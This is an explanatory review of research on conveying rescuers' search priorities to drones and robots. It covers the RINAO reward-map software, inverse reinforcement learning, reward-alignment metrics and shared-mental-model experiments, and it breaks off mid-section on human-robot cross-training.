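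Meadows and canyons often have irregular outlines, so the software splits a sketch of one into simpler pieces and uses the highest probability from any piece. This is quick but can produce odd results. For example, a cell in the gap of a horseshoe-shaped meadow may count as both east and west of it.

The reward for a cell is a weighted sum of all these features, as in the earlier example of the trail and the stream, but the operator never types in the weights. The software starts with a Gaussian prior for each weight, a bell curve around an initial guess. For an ordinary map feature, the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 10, so the operator may value the feature or want to avoid it. For a feature from a phrase, the mean is 1.5 and the spread is 6, because an operator who sketches a field and refers to it is probably interested in it. For a priority, the mean is 6 and the spread is 3,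 a higher and more confident guess. Ray and colleagues adjusted these settings by hand, using data from the earlier study and pilot trials.

The points then show the software how to revise its guesses. It assumes that an operator is more likely to put a "visit" mark on a cell with a high reward, and calculates the probability with a logistic function:

P = exp(r) / (1 + exp(r))

A reward of 0 gives an even chance of "visit" or "avoid". Operators sometimes make mistakes or mark a place for reasons that the map's features don't represent. The software therefore has an accuracy parameter of 0.9, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that the operator meant the opposite of the mark. This changes the probability of a "visit" mark from P to 0.9P + 0.1(1 − P).

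Consider a cell 100 metres from a trail, at a resolution of 100 metres. The operator has made trails a priority but hasn't placed any points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trail feature | exp(−100/100) | 0.37 |
| Reward | 6 × 0.37 | about 2.2 |
| Chance of a "visit" mark | exp(2.2) / (1 + exp(2.2)) | about 0.90 |
| After allowing for error | 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 | about 0.82 |

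The other map features add nothing at this stage because their weights start at 0.

Once the operator has placed some points on the map, the software estimates weights that make those points probable while staying close to the initial guesses. Suppose nobody has made trails a priority and the operator places one "visit" point directly on a trail. If the spreads are variances and no other feature is involved, the most probable weight for trails rises from 0 to about 1.5. Ten such points raise it to about 3.3. Selecting trails as a priority from the menu has a larger effect, because it starts the weight at 6.

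Because the software allows for operator error, a single "avoid" mark on a high-priority trail lowers the most probable weight only from 6 to about 5.9. Without that allowance, the weight would fall to about 3.1. This protects the map from accidental marks, but the software can't distinguish them from deliberate ones, which an operator might make because a ground team had just checked that stretch.

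The exact probabilities have no simple formula when there are many weights and marks, so RINAO uses the Laplace approximation. This method finds the most probable combination of weights, measures how steeply the probability falls around it, and replaces the true distribution with a bell curve that has the same peak and curvature. The steeper the peak, the more precisely the marks determine the weights. In the 2023 version, the calculation took less than a second on an ordinary laptop. In the worst case, doubling the number of features multiplies the work by eight.

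### Why another program plans the route

RINAO outputs a map of values, not a flight path. A separate planner has to combine the map with the drone's speed, battery and other duties. In principle, the planner can simply add the operator's reward for a place to the reward it already uses.

In the 2023 system, Ray and colleagues gave the planner 1,000 points for finding the missing person, subtracted 1 point for every step, and added the operator's reward for each cell the first time the drone visited it. The reward for finding the person had to exceed the highest value on the operator's map. Otherwise, the drone would tend to seek out the places the operator valued most and ignore evidence of where the person was.

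The planner also kept its own estimate of the person's location and updated it with what the drone observed. The researchers could have used the operator's map as that estimate, but they kept the two separate. The distinction is important at Brainard Lake, where the operator gives the northern valley a low value because another team is there, not because the man is unlikely to be there.

Separating goals from routes also lets the operator describe the mission in more detail. Ray and colleagues mention a robot search system that combines the two and limits the operator to yes-or-no feedback. They also considered inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of the behaviour a person wants, which for a drone would be flight paths. But rescuers may not know which path suits the aircraft best, and a path only indirectly shows that streams matter.

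An operator can use the same map while delegating more or less of the flying. The magazine Aerospace America describes flight tests of SAFARI, related software from Ray's university. Thirty-four people, half of whom had never operated a drone, searched a campus for six traffic cones that represented radioactive debris. They had 40 minutes, during which they also had to avoid simulated helicopter traffic, listen to radio messages and deal with distracting tasks. They could let the drone plan a search from the reward map, give it a few waypoints to connect, or direct it by joystick. People who used the reward map found more cones and were more aware of the situation. This is encouraging, but if participants chose their own level of automation, the more capable ones may have been more willing to use the map.

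Because of this separation, an accurate map doesn't guarantee the right flight. The 2023 planner subtracts 1 point per step, so a cell worth 2.2 points would justify a detour of two steps. If another planner subtracted 5 points per step, the same cell would justify no detour, even though the operator's preferences hadn't changed.

A newer design also separates setting priorities from planning routes, but the operator no longer sets the priorities. In *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to read the clues and give cells priorities from 0 to 1. For example, a distress call might mention a father with a seven-year-old child and the sound of running water. The LLM can infer that they are probably near a stream and limit the search to distances the child could walk. A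 separate optimiser then assigns drones to cells and checks that each drone has enough energy to return. In simulations, this combination consistently found all the victims. None of the six methods without an LLM did so, and an LLM that assigned the drones directly was considerably less reliable.

These results weaken the argument that software cannot use an incident's particular clues. They don't address Ray and colleagues' other objection, that a competent operator would still have to review any plan from such a model before flying it. Zhang and colleagues' priorities represent where victims are likely to be, whereas RINAO's represent where the operator wants the drone to look. The two can differ, as they do in the northern valley. An LLM could draft a map for the operator to correct, which might save time without hiding the LLM's interpretation.

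### How operators check the interpretation

When the operator presses "save", RINAO recalculates the rewards and displays them as transparent magenta circles, larger for higher values. The operator can then change an input and save again. One rescuer in the trial went through 17 rounds before being satisfied, and still said they might redo it now that they understood how the system interpreted their inputs. Others noticed flow lines they hadn't seen on the map they were given.

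This resembles an army back-brief, but it covers more than the intended plan. A planned route shows only the places the drone is due to visit. The reward map also ranks the places it might search if fog covered the trail, so an operator can discover before launch that the map assigns no value to a sheltered slope.

The circles show the total for each cell, which can hide the reason for it. If a trail follows a stream along the southern valley, a high weight for either would produce much the same line of large circles. The operator could approve the map without noticing that the software had given the weight to the wrong one, and the mistake would matter only where the trail and the stream separated. Ray and colleagues also left the software's uncertainty out of the display to keep it simple, so an operator can't see which values come from firm evidence and which are little more than initial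 guesses.

The repeated corrections also change the operator's model of the software. The rescuer who made 17 attempts was learning how to express a goal in a form that RINAO would interpret correctly. Human teammates adapt to each other, but here the operator does nearly all the lasting adaptation. RINAO doesn't carry preferences over from one calculation to the next or learn what a particular operator means by "near". Ray and colleagues suggest that future versions could.

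### What the map leaves out

RINAO doesn't let operators specify the order in which the drone searches places. An operator can value the trail more than the meadows, but can't tell the drone to finish the trail before starting on the meadows. The planner may have the drone photograph a meadow first because it lies on the way. This could be a sensible use of the battery in a hasty search, but it would be wrong if a ground team were waiting for news about the trail.

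The map data also omitted peaks and ridges. Of the features RINAO couldn't take into account, these were the ones that rescuers in the trial considered most often. An operator can sketch one ridge and ask the drone to go near it, but to tell the drone that ridges matter everywhere, the operator would need to sketch each one or have the elevation data that Ray and colleagues propose to add.

A weighted sum can't directly express a preference that applies only under a certain condition. For example, a rescuer at Brainard Lake might want the drone to check trails only where the land gives shelter from the west wind. If the operator values trails and sketches the sheltered slopes, the software gives some credit to every trail and some to every sheltered slope. Sheltered trails get the most, but exposed trails still count as worth searching. The operator can mark exposed stretches to avoid, but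 this takes more work than stating the preference in a sentence.

RINAO's largest omission is the reason for a preference. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* divides an operator's intent into "why" (including the meaning of the situation and the goals within it), "what" (including trade-offs among objectives) and "how" (physical actions). RINAO records trade-offs among places, which belong to "what". Suppose the rescuer marks the sheltered slopes because of yesterday's storm, and then learns that the man was seen in the valley this morning. A teammate who knew the reason might ask whether the slopes still mattered, but RINAO will keep prioritizing them until the operator changes the inputs.

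RINAO partly reflects how human teammates communicate. Rescuers preparing a search agree on the important features of the landscape, point at the map, name landmarks and refer to places by direction. RINAO keeps all of these and lets the operator add information during the mission. It leaves out free wording, explanations and most of the back-and-forth of conversation, since the drone responds with a map and doesn't ask questions.

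Ray told Aerospace America that ideally an operator could just say, "Follow the stream up the hill and go south of the farm." RINAO can handle "south of the farm" if the operator sketches the farm. For the stream, the operator could make flow lines a priority or place points along it, but neither lets the operator specify that the drone should follow it uphill. Ray also wants future software to ask the operator to clarify what they are looking for. *HARPS* (2021), an earlier project Ray and Ahmed worked on, let a drone ask people about its surroundings and its target. Future software would extend those questions to the operator's priorities.

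### Calling a play

Christopher Miller, who has worked on delegating tasks to drones since the 1990s, borrowed a different way of communicating from sports teams. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes a "play" as a prepared package of goals and partly specified methods that has a simple name. In American football, a captain can call a "Hail Mary", in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players know the goal but still decide many details themselves. The captain can also adjust the play, for instance by telling four players which paths to run.

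Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes a drone play called "Overfly target", which includes launching an aircraft, flying to the target and photographing it. An operator can call the whole play and leave the details to the software, or take over part of it and specify the waypoints. IMPACT, a control station built for the US Air Force, uses the same method for defending a base. Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, explain that when its operator calls for air surveillance of a building, the software recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, plans a route around no-fly zones and warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

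Plays can express things that RINAO cannot, such as a definite order of steps, and an experienced operator can call one in a few words. However, someone must first have prepared a suitable task. A play for searching a trail would save the Brainard Lake rescuer time, but it wouldn't account for this hiker probably having looked for shelter from the west. Ray and colleagues object that an operator can modify each task but has no systematic way to state preferences across the whole mission. The two approaches could be combined, with a play providing the sequence and a reward map showing where to concentrate within each step.

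Both still rely on shared rules and priorities that the operator doesn't state. Miller calls these a "backplane", and notes that no captain has to tell football players not to shoot their opponents. Some control systems already contain a little of this backplane, such as an instruction to return to a set point when the radio signal fails. Miller also wants software to use the backplane before a task begins, so that a drone warns its operator if a play would leave it dangerously low on fuel.

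## Whether the drone's priorities matched the rescuers'

Ray and colleagues tested RINAO with ten public-safety experts and concluded that it aligns the software's priorities with the operator's effectively and efficiently. The evidence is good for efficiency but weaker for effectiveness, because the trial mainly showed that RINAO did about as well as an older method, and neither matched the rescuers' priorities closely.

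### Measuring agreement about priorities

Researchers can read the weights in a drone's reward function from its software, but a rescuer has no list of numbers to compare them with. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) therefore uses four tasks that people can do, each producing something that researchers can compare with the reward function.

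| Measure | What the person does | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Writes down the features that matter and ranks them | The person's list and the software's |
| Feature ranking | Picks the important features from a prepared list and ranks them | The person's list and the software's |
| Best demonstration | Draws an ideal route | The value of that route and of the software's best route |
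| Preference elicitation | Chooses between pairs of prepared routes | The person's choices and the software's |

The score for the two ranking tasks is the number of items the person and the software share, divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Each feature counts as an item, and so does each comparison between two features. Suppose a rescuer cares about trails and streams, in that order. This gives three items: trails, streams, and "trails above streams". The software's order is trails, streams, woods, which gives six items: three features and three comparisons. The software matches all three of the rescuer's items, but including woods adds three more, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

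These comparisons use the size of each weight and ignore whether it is positive or negative. If a rescuer ranked buildings first because the drone should avoid them, software that steered the drone toward buildings above everything else would still be scored as ranking buildings correctly. The two tasks with routes can catch this mistake.

For the best demonstration, the score is

1 − (R_software − R_person) / R_software

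where R_software is the total reward of the software's best route and R_person is the total reward of the route the person drew. Both totals come from the software's own reward function, so the formula simplifies to R_person / R_software. If the software's route earns 40 points and the rescuer's earns 18, the score is 0.45. For preference elicitation, the score is the share of pairs on which the person and the software agree.

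Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, reports that an experiment with human participants validated the four measures. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures whose scores rise and fall together, found two components. Feature alignment is the similarity between the person's features and weights and the software's. Policy alignment is the similarity between the behaviour each would choose. This result is a good reason to test both, since software can use the right features and still choose the wrong route, but it doesn't establish that a high score leads to a successful mission. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures that researchers commonly use when robots learn reward functions from people, and showed that both main kinds can fail to indicate how good the robot's behaviour is. For example, two very different sets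 of weights can produce the same route, and a small change in one weight can send a drone up a different valley.

### Learning priorities from routes

Ray and colleagues compared RINAO with inverse reinforcement learning, which in this trial worked out each rescuer's reward function from routes they drew on a map. The researchers used a standard version, the maximum-margin method, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. It assumes that the person's route is better than the alternatives, and looks for the weights that make it better by the widest margin:

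maximise m, where w · f(person's route) ≥ w · f(alternative) + m for every alternative

Here w is the list of weights, and f is the list of totals for each feature along a route. The method limits the overall size of the weights, because otherwise it could widen the margin by multiplying them all by ten. It then plans the best route under those weights, adds that route to the alternatives and repeats the calculation.

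Suppose the rescuer's route covers 20 trail cells and 5 stream cells, and the only alternative so far covers 8 and 12. The weights that favor the rescuer's route by the widest margin are 0.86 for trails and −0.50 for streams, as if the rescuer wanted to avoid water. But under those weights, the planner finds a higher-scoring route with 22 trail cells and no stream cells. To put the rescuer's route ahead of both alternatives, the method changes the weights to 0.65 for trails and 0.76 for streams. Streams now count for more than trails, although the rescuer's route covers four times as many trail cells. Further rounds could change the weights again, but the example shows how ambiguous a route can be as evidence of priorities.

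The baseline was given the areas and phrases that the rescuers had entered in RINAO, but it learned its weights only from their routes. Ray and colleagues turned each method's weights into a flight using a simple planner that they compare to the video game Pac-Man. The simulated drone collects the reward in each cell once and stops after 50 moves. Rewards count for 5 per cent less with each move.

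### Ten experts and one search

The ten participants were 22 to 79 years old and had 1 to 60 years of public safety experience, with a median of 13.5. All had basic training, plus either a US drone pilot's certificate or a course in managing searches. Each met one-on-one with a researcher, learned the interface on a tablet, then worked through the Brainard Lake scenario, which covered about 39 square kilometres of wilderness.

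Once they were satisfied with RINAO's reward map, the participants did Sanneman and Shah's four tasks. They drew an ideal route from each of four launch sites and chose between 12 pairs of prepared routes, but nobody flew an aircraft. Ray and colleagues added a fifth measure, for which participants rated 21 places from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit).

| Measure | Best possible | RINAO | Baseline | p-value |
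|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Feature ranking | 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Preference elicitation | 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Best demonstration | 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Location error | 0 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

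RINAO had the better average on all five measures, but only two of the differences were significant. One, in free response, was just 0.01, which would hardly matter in a search. A difference that small can be significant if it goes the same way for nearly everyone. The other, in location error, was much larger. However, making five comparisons raises the odds that at least one will be significant by chance. A common correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, and the difference in location error would then no longer be significant.

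With only ten participants, the study could also have missed real differences, and RINAO's lead in the best demonstration (p = 0.065) could well be one of them. The results fit Ray and colleagues' statement that RINAO meets or exceeds the baseline, though a system that does so can still be far from what the operator wants.

### How close the match was

The free-response scores were low for both methods. Ray and colleagues attribute this to participants listing few features, 6.3 on average, and to some misunderstanding the question. One wrote "Footprints", which matter to a searcher but aren't a feature of the map. Others named peaks and ridges, which were missing from RINAO's map data.

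Such gaps lower the score sharply. Suppose a rescuer and the software each have six features, share three of them, and rank those three in the same order. Each list has 21 items, 6 features and 15 comparisons. The lists share only 6 of 36 distinct items, which gives a score of 0.17. A score of 0.18 could therefore mean that the software has half of the rescuer's features and ranks them correctly, though missing the other half could still be serious in a search.

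The average feature-ranking score of 0.43 is even harder to interpret, because software that ranks the rescuer's priorities perfectly can score about the same as a random order. If both lists contain the same six features and agree on 7 of the 15 pairwise comparisons, the score is 13/29, or 0.45, which is about what a random order would typically get. If the rescuer picks only four features, and the software ranks those four perfectly but also gives some weight to the other two, the score is 10/21, or 0.48.

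RINAO also had an advantage in this task because its operators could set priorities directly and then had to say which features were important. The baseline had to infer their priorities from routes and still scored 0.39. If participants had kept the same priorities throughout, this advantage would probably have given RINAO a clearer lead.

In the preference task, RINAO and the rescuers agreed 57 per cent of the time. Guessing would produce agreement on about half of the pairs for which the rescuer chose a route. Ray and colleagues made the choices difficult by giving the routes conflicting goals, such as following a trail or a stream in opposite directions, so we shouldn't expect agreement near 100 per cent. But they didn't test whether 57 per cent was better than guessing.

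The best-demonstration score of 0.45 means that the rescuers' ideal routes earned less than half as much reward on RINAO's map as the software's routes did. Some of this gap may reflect how the planner discounts cells the drone reaches later, rather than a difference in priorities. A cell reached on the thirtieth move counts for less than a quarter of its value, so a rescuer who would fly 3 kilometres to a promising valley could score badly even if the software gave the valley the right value.

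From one participant's routes, the baseline learned weights that sent the drone through a no-fly area to follow a trail. With RINAO's weights, the planner explored permitted trails and avoided roads. Another participant drew three routes through an upper valley, but both methods sent the drone to the lower valley, which the same participant had marked as a priority. It isn't clear whether the routes or the marks reflected the participant's real goal. The participant may have changed their mind, or may have used the marks to show where to search and the routes to suggest how to fly.

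Other participants also used the same inputs for different purposes. One assumed a starting point and placed waypoints leading to an area for the drone to explore. Another marked places that might attract a lost person. RINAO treats every "visit" mark as evidence that the features there are valuable. If the first participant placed a waypoint in a meadow only because it was on the way, RINAO would rate similar places as more valuable.

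RINAO's results would be easier to judge alongside a measure of how often two people agree. Two experienced rescuers could enter their priorities for the same search and do the same tasks, and researchers could score one rescuer's answers against the other's. RINAO's 57 per cent on route choices would be impressive if the rescuers agreed on 60 per cent of them, but poor if they agreed on 90 per cent. Researchers could also ask a rescuer to repeat the tasks a week later, since software can't be expected to match a person more closely than the person matches themselves.

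The strict figure of 34 per cent for army officers who chose what their commander wanted can't be used for this comparison. Those officers picked an action after their plan had failed, whereas the rescuers' tasks concerned the situation they had just planned for. The trial at Brainard Lake included no surprises, such as fog or the missing man's jacket turning up on the wrong side of the ridge. The study therefore doesn't show whether RINAO's priorities would remain a good guide after a surprise.

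### Dividing the location error by uncertainty

The location error gives RINAO its largest lead on any measure of alignment, but the formula makes the result difficult to trust:

error = Σ (software's rating − rescuer's rating)² / variance

The variance is the software's estimate of how uncertain it is about the value it gives a place, and the sum covers all 21 places. Suppose two methods both rate a campsite one point too high, but one reports a variance of 2 and the other a variance of 10. Their errors are then 0.5 and 0.1, so the less certain method appears five times better even though both made the same mistake. A method could bring its error close to 0 by reporting very high uncertainty everywhere. Statisticians usually prevent this by adding a penalty that grows with the variance, but this formula has none.

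The published averages are also surprisingly small. Ray and colleagues converted the software's values to the rescuers' whole-number scale, so any wrong rating adds at least 1 before division by the variance. At a place with a variance of 10, a one-point mistake would add 0.1, which is four times RINAO's average total for all 21 places. Either RINAO rated nearly every place exactly right, its stated variances were large, or the calculation included some scaling that the formula omits. Reporting the errors before the division would show how often each method was wrong.

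The conversion to whole numbers may add errors of its own. It divides the software's values across the map into four equal groups, so a quarter of the map is rated "avoid" even if the rescuer doesn't want the drone to avoid anything.

Ray and colleagues suggest that RINAO did better on this measure because it accounts more directly for uncertainty about each feature's weight. They add that Sanneman and Shah's measures may be deficient because they don't consider uncertainty. This argument has some merit, since a drone that is wrong but uncertain could ask before acting. But RINAO currently neither asks questions nor shows its uncertainty to the operator, so the operator doesn't benefit from that uncertainty being tracked.

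### Speed, data and ease of use

RINAO's advantage in speed is much clearer. On an ordinary laptop, it calculated the weights in an average of 1.74 seconds, compared with 13.97 seconds for the baseline. Over the 17 rounds of inputs that one participant went through, the total wait would be about half a minute with RINAO and about four minutes with the baseline, a difference that an operator who needs to change priorities during a search would notice.

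RINAO also needed only about 1.6 per cent as much data, but this figure exaggerates the saving in effort. The researchers counted points on the map, and a route contains many points even if the operator draws it with one stroke of a finger. They left out sketches and phrases because both methods used them. The time participants spent on each kind of input would be a better measure. One participant said it was hard to choose a single flight path, which supports Ray and colleagues' view that asking for places is easier than asking for routes.

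Participants varied widely in how much they entered. One participant entered 9 phrases, 10 priorities and 190 points. Another entered one phrase, two priorities and six points, and said they would rather plan particular flights in more detail.

RINAO scored 73 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, somewhat above average. Its highest score on a single question, 3.4 out of 4, was on whether people would need technical support to use it, and its lowest, 2.4, was for confidence in using it. Ray and colleagues consider the 3.4 validation of the inputs, especially of how they reflect communication between human teammates. But the question doesn't measure that, because people can find a system easy to use even if its inputs don't resemble human communication.

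### Did the robot learn the goal, or did the operator learn the robot?

The participants did the alignment tasks after seeing RINAO's map and revising it to their satisfaction, but they hadn't seen the baseline's map. Their answers may therefore have moved towards RINAO's interpretation, which would raise RINAO's scores without the software having learned more about their original priorities.

The 17 rounds of revision and the three ways of keeping the drone in the southern valley suggest that operators were still learning to use the software. Two participants found it confusing that several inputs could convey the same direction. Participants also disagreed more about whether the system was inconsistent than about any other usability question. Ray and colleagues recommend more training. Most participants had spent less than an hour with RINAO, while public safety drone crews spend dozens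 of hours learning their equipment.

Training could improve the match by teaching operators to express their goals accurately. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) similarly argues for showing people what a robot has inferred, because people who can see the gaps in its understanding can teach it more efficiently. But in a series of experiments, Sanneman found signs of a trade-off between giving people complete information about a reward function and keeping their workload low. Explanations that grouped details into broader concepts seemed promising if the concepts suited the task and the person.

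But operators might also change their goals to fit the software. A rescuer who can't easily tell RINAO that ridges matter might stop thinking about ridges and concentrate on trails. The scores would then rise even though the search was worse. Some changes of this kind could help, since the map can draw a rescuer's attention to a useful flow line.

Researchers could separate these effects by recording each rescuer's priorities before they see the software's map and again after the last revision. The software would have learned the goal if it came to match the original priorities, but if it matched only the later ones, the rescuer would have adapted to the software. Another experienced rescuer could then judge whether that change improved the search. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research in this area, concludes that researchers still poorly understand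 how to assess alignment while people and machines keep influencing each other.

### Ranking whole outcomes

A newer measure doesn't require people to name features at all. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank whole courses of events and then check whether a reward function puts them in the same order. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

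(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward function treats as equal, and Y counts pairs that only the person treats as equal. The result runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is a self-driving car. A safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A way of driving that has a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 points on average. The reward function therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The safe trip, staying parked, the crash and the gamble make six pairs. The person's ranking matches the reward function's on five pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient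 is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it is the same whether the reversed pair involves a one-in-ten chance of a crash or two almost identical safe trips. An operator would also need to see which pairs were reversed.

The ability to rank gambles would be useful for a search drone. A rescuer could compare photographing the whole trail at a 10 per cent risk of losing the drone with photographing half of it safely. A list of features or a single drawn route doesn't show which option the rescuer prefers. The coefficient also puts RINAO's preference score on a more informative scale. If no answers were "unsure", agreement on 57 per cent of pairs would give a coefficient of 0.57 − 0.43, or 0.14, while guessing would give about 0.

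Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn reward, chose between pairs of reward functions for a simple game about finding food and water. They could see a ranking of 12 sample games. They picked the reward function that trained the better player 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when a chart also showed where the rankings differed. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale with the coefficient, and to 1.83 with the chart as well.

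These are large improvements, but the participants had an easier job than a rescue team would have. The researchers told them that an expert had made the ranking, but had generated it from the game's score. In a real search, someone would have to do the ranking, and the study didn't count the time this would take. Three participants also chose perfectly without the coefficient.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners a more realistic task: setting eight weights from scratch so that software would learn to land a simulated spacecraft. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the coefficient. Software trained on the resulting reward functions landed successfully 63 per cent of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent in the group without it (p = 0.042). The work was still laborious,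 and people made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and about 50 without. The researchers therefore developed a way for software to learn weights that maximise an approximation of the coefficient. Testing those weights would require a fresh set of rankings, because a high score on the rankings used for training would be weak evidence of agreement.

The choice of outcomes to rank also limits what the coefficient can detect. In the food-and-water game, 12 well-chosen examples gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but according to the 2025 paper, examples from only one kind of situation can miss disagreements elsewhere. If a rescuer ranks only flights in clear weather, the coefficient could be close to 1 even if the drone would make the wrong choice in fog.

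## Two experiments on shared models in human-robot teams

The trial at Brainard Lake compared a drone's priorities with its operator's, but it didn't test whether a closer match makes a team perform better. Researchers often cite two laboratory experiments as evidence that shared models help human-robot teams. One gave two robots a common store of knowledge, and the other had a person and a robot swap jobs during training. Both found large improvements, but neither varied whether the person and the robots agreed about the purpose of the work.

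### Two repair robots on a simulated spacecraft

In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, 2020), each participant played an astronaut orbiting Mars in virtual reality. The astronaut's main job was to map rocks and radiation zones on Mars, using coordinates that a rover announced once a minute. Meanwhile, fuel tubes kept failing in the spacecraft's three wings, which held 24 tubes each. The astronaut had to switch off a damaged tube before one of two robots could repair it, and could give the robots spoken commands or ask them where they were and which tubes were damaged.

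The robots also worked without commands. Each one checked its wing, drove to the most damaged tube and repaired it if it was off. If the tube was still on, the robot notified the astronaut and went to the next. After finishing a wing, it moved to another that, as far as it knew, had no robot.

The robots stored what they knew as logical statements, following a framework that Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams proposed in 2017. The framework can represent each team member's abilities, knowledge, goals and duties, as well as who outranks whom. For example, Believes(R1, at(R2, Beta)) records robot one's estimate that robot two is in the Beta wing. When every robot holds that estimate, the statement becomes CommonBelief(at(R2, Beta)). Rules then connect such statements to behaviour, as in this one about commands:

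Proposes(H, R1, g) ∧ Superior(H, R1) ∧ Available-For(R1, g) ⇒ Accepts(R1, H, g)

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "then". Robot one accepts goal g if the human H proposes it, H outranks the robot, and the robot is available for that goal. The rule makes the robots obedient, but it gives them no estimate of why the astronaut wants a tube repaired.

For half of the participants, the two robots shared one knowledge base. For the others, each robot had its own, and the robots couldn't communicate. The astronaut could pass on news, such as "Robot Two is moving to Alpha", but people in both groups rarely did. Robots with separate knowledge therefore often had outdated information about each other. Both might go to the same wing, or one might spend 30 seconds travelling to a wing that the other had just repaired.

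| Measure | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.024 |
| Tubes repaired | 35% | 54% | 0.001 |
| Task duration | 516 s | 689 s | 0.003 |
| Average time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s | 0.145 |
| Workload rating | 4.24 | 4.12 | 0.56 |
| Situation awareness rating | 5.73 | 5.59 | 0.73 |

A longer duration was better in this task, since a team that repaired nothing would last only 326 seconds. The robots understood and could carry out about half of the astronauts' instructions in both groups, so the improvement didn't come from clearer commands. Gervits and colleagues think the robots needed less supervision, which left people more time for the map. People would then have put the effort they saved into their main job, which would also explain why workload stayed the same.

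### How strong the spacecraft result is

The analysis covers only 26 of the 36 participants, 13 in each group. Sharing knowledge raised map accuracy by 18 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 33 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small or very large.

Gervits and colleagues excluded two people because of technical problems and eight for not following the instructions. They identified those eight by a very short task duration, a score of zero on the map, or both, so they used the outcomes they were studying to decide whose results to count. Excluding the eight made the benefit of shared knowledge look smaller than it was if most of them had robots with separate knowledge, and larger if most had robots with shared knowledge.

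The groups also heard slightly different instructions. The experimenters told people in the shared-knowledge group that their robots could share information and use it in the task. Those people may have checked on the robots less because they expected them to coordinate, so some of the improvement could have come from the instructions.

An earlier online study, *Shared Mental Models to Support Distributed Human-Robot Teaming in Space*, supports the main finding. Gervits, Fong and Scheutz had 70 people supervise two simulated flying robots that searched a spacecraft for tools and shut off damaged panels. Teams whose robots shared knowledge finished in 8.2 minutes on average, compared with 10.0 minutes for the others. Workload again didn't differ significantly. Repeated actions fell from 49 to 2, but this was almost inevitable, because the researchers had programmed the robots that shared knowledge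 not to repeat each other's work. The time saved is more informative, since it shows that repetition slowed the other teams.

### Whose knowledge the robots shared

The robots in the spacecraft experiment shared knowledge only with each other. Gervits and colleagues say that they didn't represent the human's knowledge or goals, and leave this for future work. They distinguish the "robot shared mental model" they tested from a "human-robot" one, which would include what the person knows and believes.

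*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, criticises this use of the term. In the older research on human teams, a shared mental model exists when teammates' knowledge overlaps, so researchers have to measure what each of them knows. Gervits and colleagues never measured the astronaut's mental model, so it is impossible to know how much of it the robots shared. The review also warns that when machines use the same memory, it may be unclear whether they are a team or a single machine with several bodies. If they are a single machine, the experiment compared one well-informed robot with two bodies to two poorly informed robots.

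Gervits and colleagues suggest that the astronaut's understanding of the ship also improved, because a robot with shared knowledge could list the damage that both robots had found and so give more complete answers. This is plausible, but people seldom asked about the state of the task, and their ratings of their own situation awareness didn't improve.

The result is still useful to an operator with several robots. If two drones are searching a valley for a hiker, a common record of the ground they have covered would stop them from photographing the same trail twice, and the operator wouldn't have to keep telling each drone what the other had done. But if both drones gave streams too much weight, they would still search the wrong places, even though they duplicated less work.

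### Swapping jobs with a drilling robot

Cross-training in human teams means teaching members about one another's jobs, sometimes by having them swap temporarily. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tested job swapping with 36 people and an industrial robot named Abbie. The person placed screws in three positions, and Abbie drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws before Abbie drilled any, while others wanted Abbie to drill each screw before they placed the next. Participants described their preference before training, and the researchers deliberately started the robot with a different approach.

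Abbie's model was a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when the results of actions are uncertain. It contains:

- the possible states of the work, such as "one screw placed, none drilled"
- the actions the robot can take
- a reward for each action in each state
- the probability that an action in one state will lead to each possible next state

In this task, the uncertainty came from the person, so the probabilities were the robot's model of what its partner would do. The robot used these probabilities and the rewards to calculate a policy, the best action to take in each state.

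Each round of cross-training took place in a simulator and had two phases. In the forward phase, the person and the robot did their normal jobs, and the robot updated its probabilities by counting what the person did. In the rotation phase, the person drilled while the robot placed screws as it expected the person to. Whenever the person took an action a in state s, the robot increased its reward for that action by a fixed amount r:

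new R(s, a) = old R(s, a) + r

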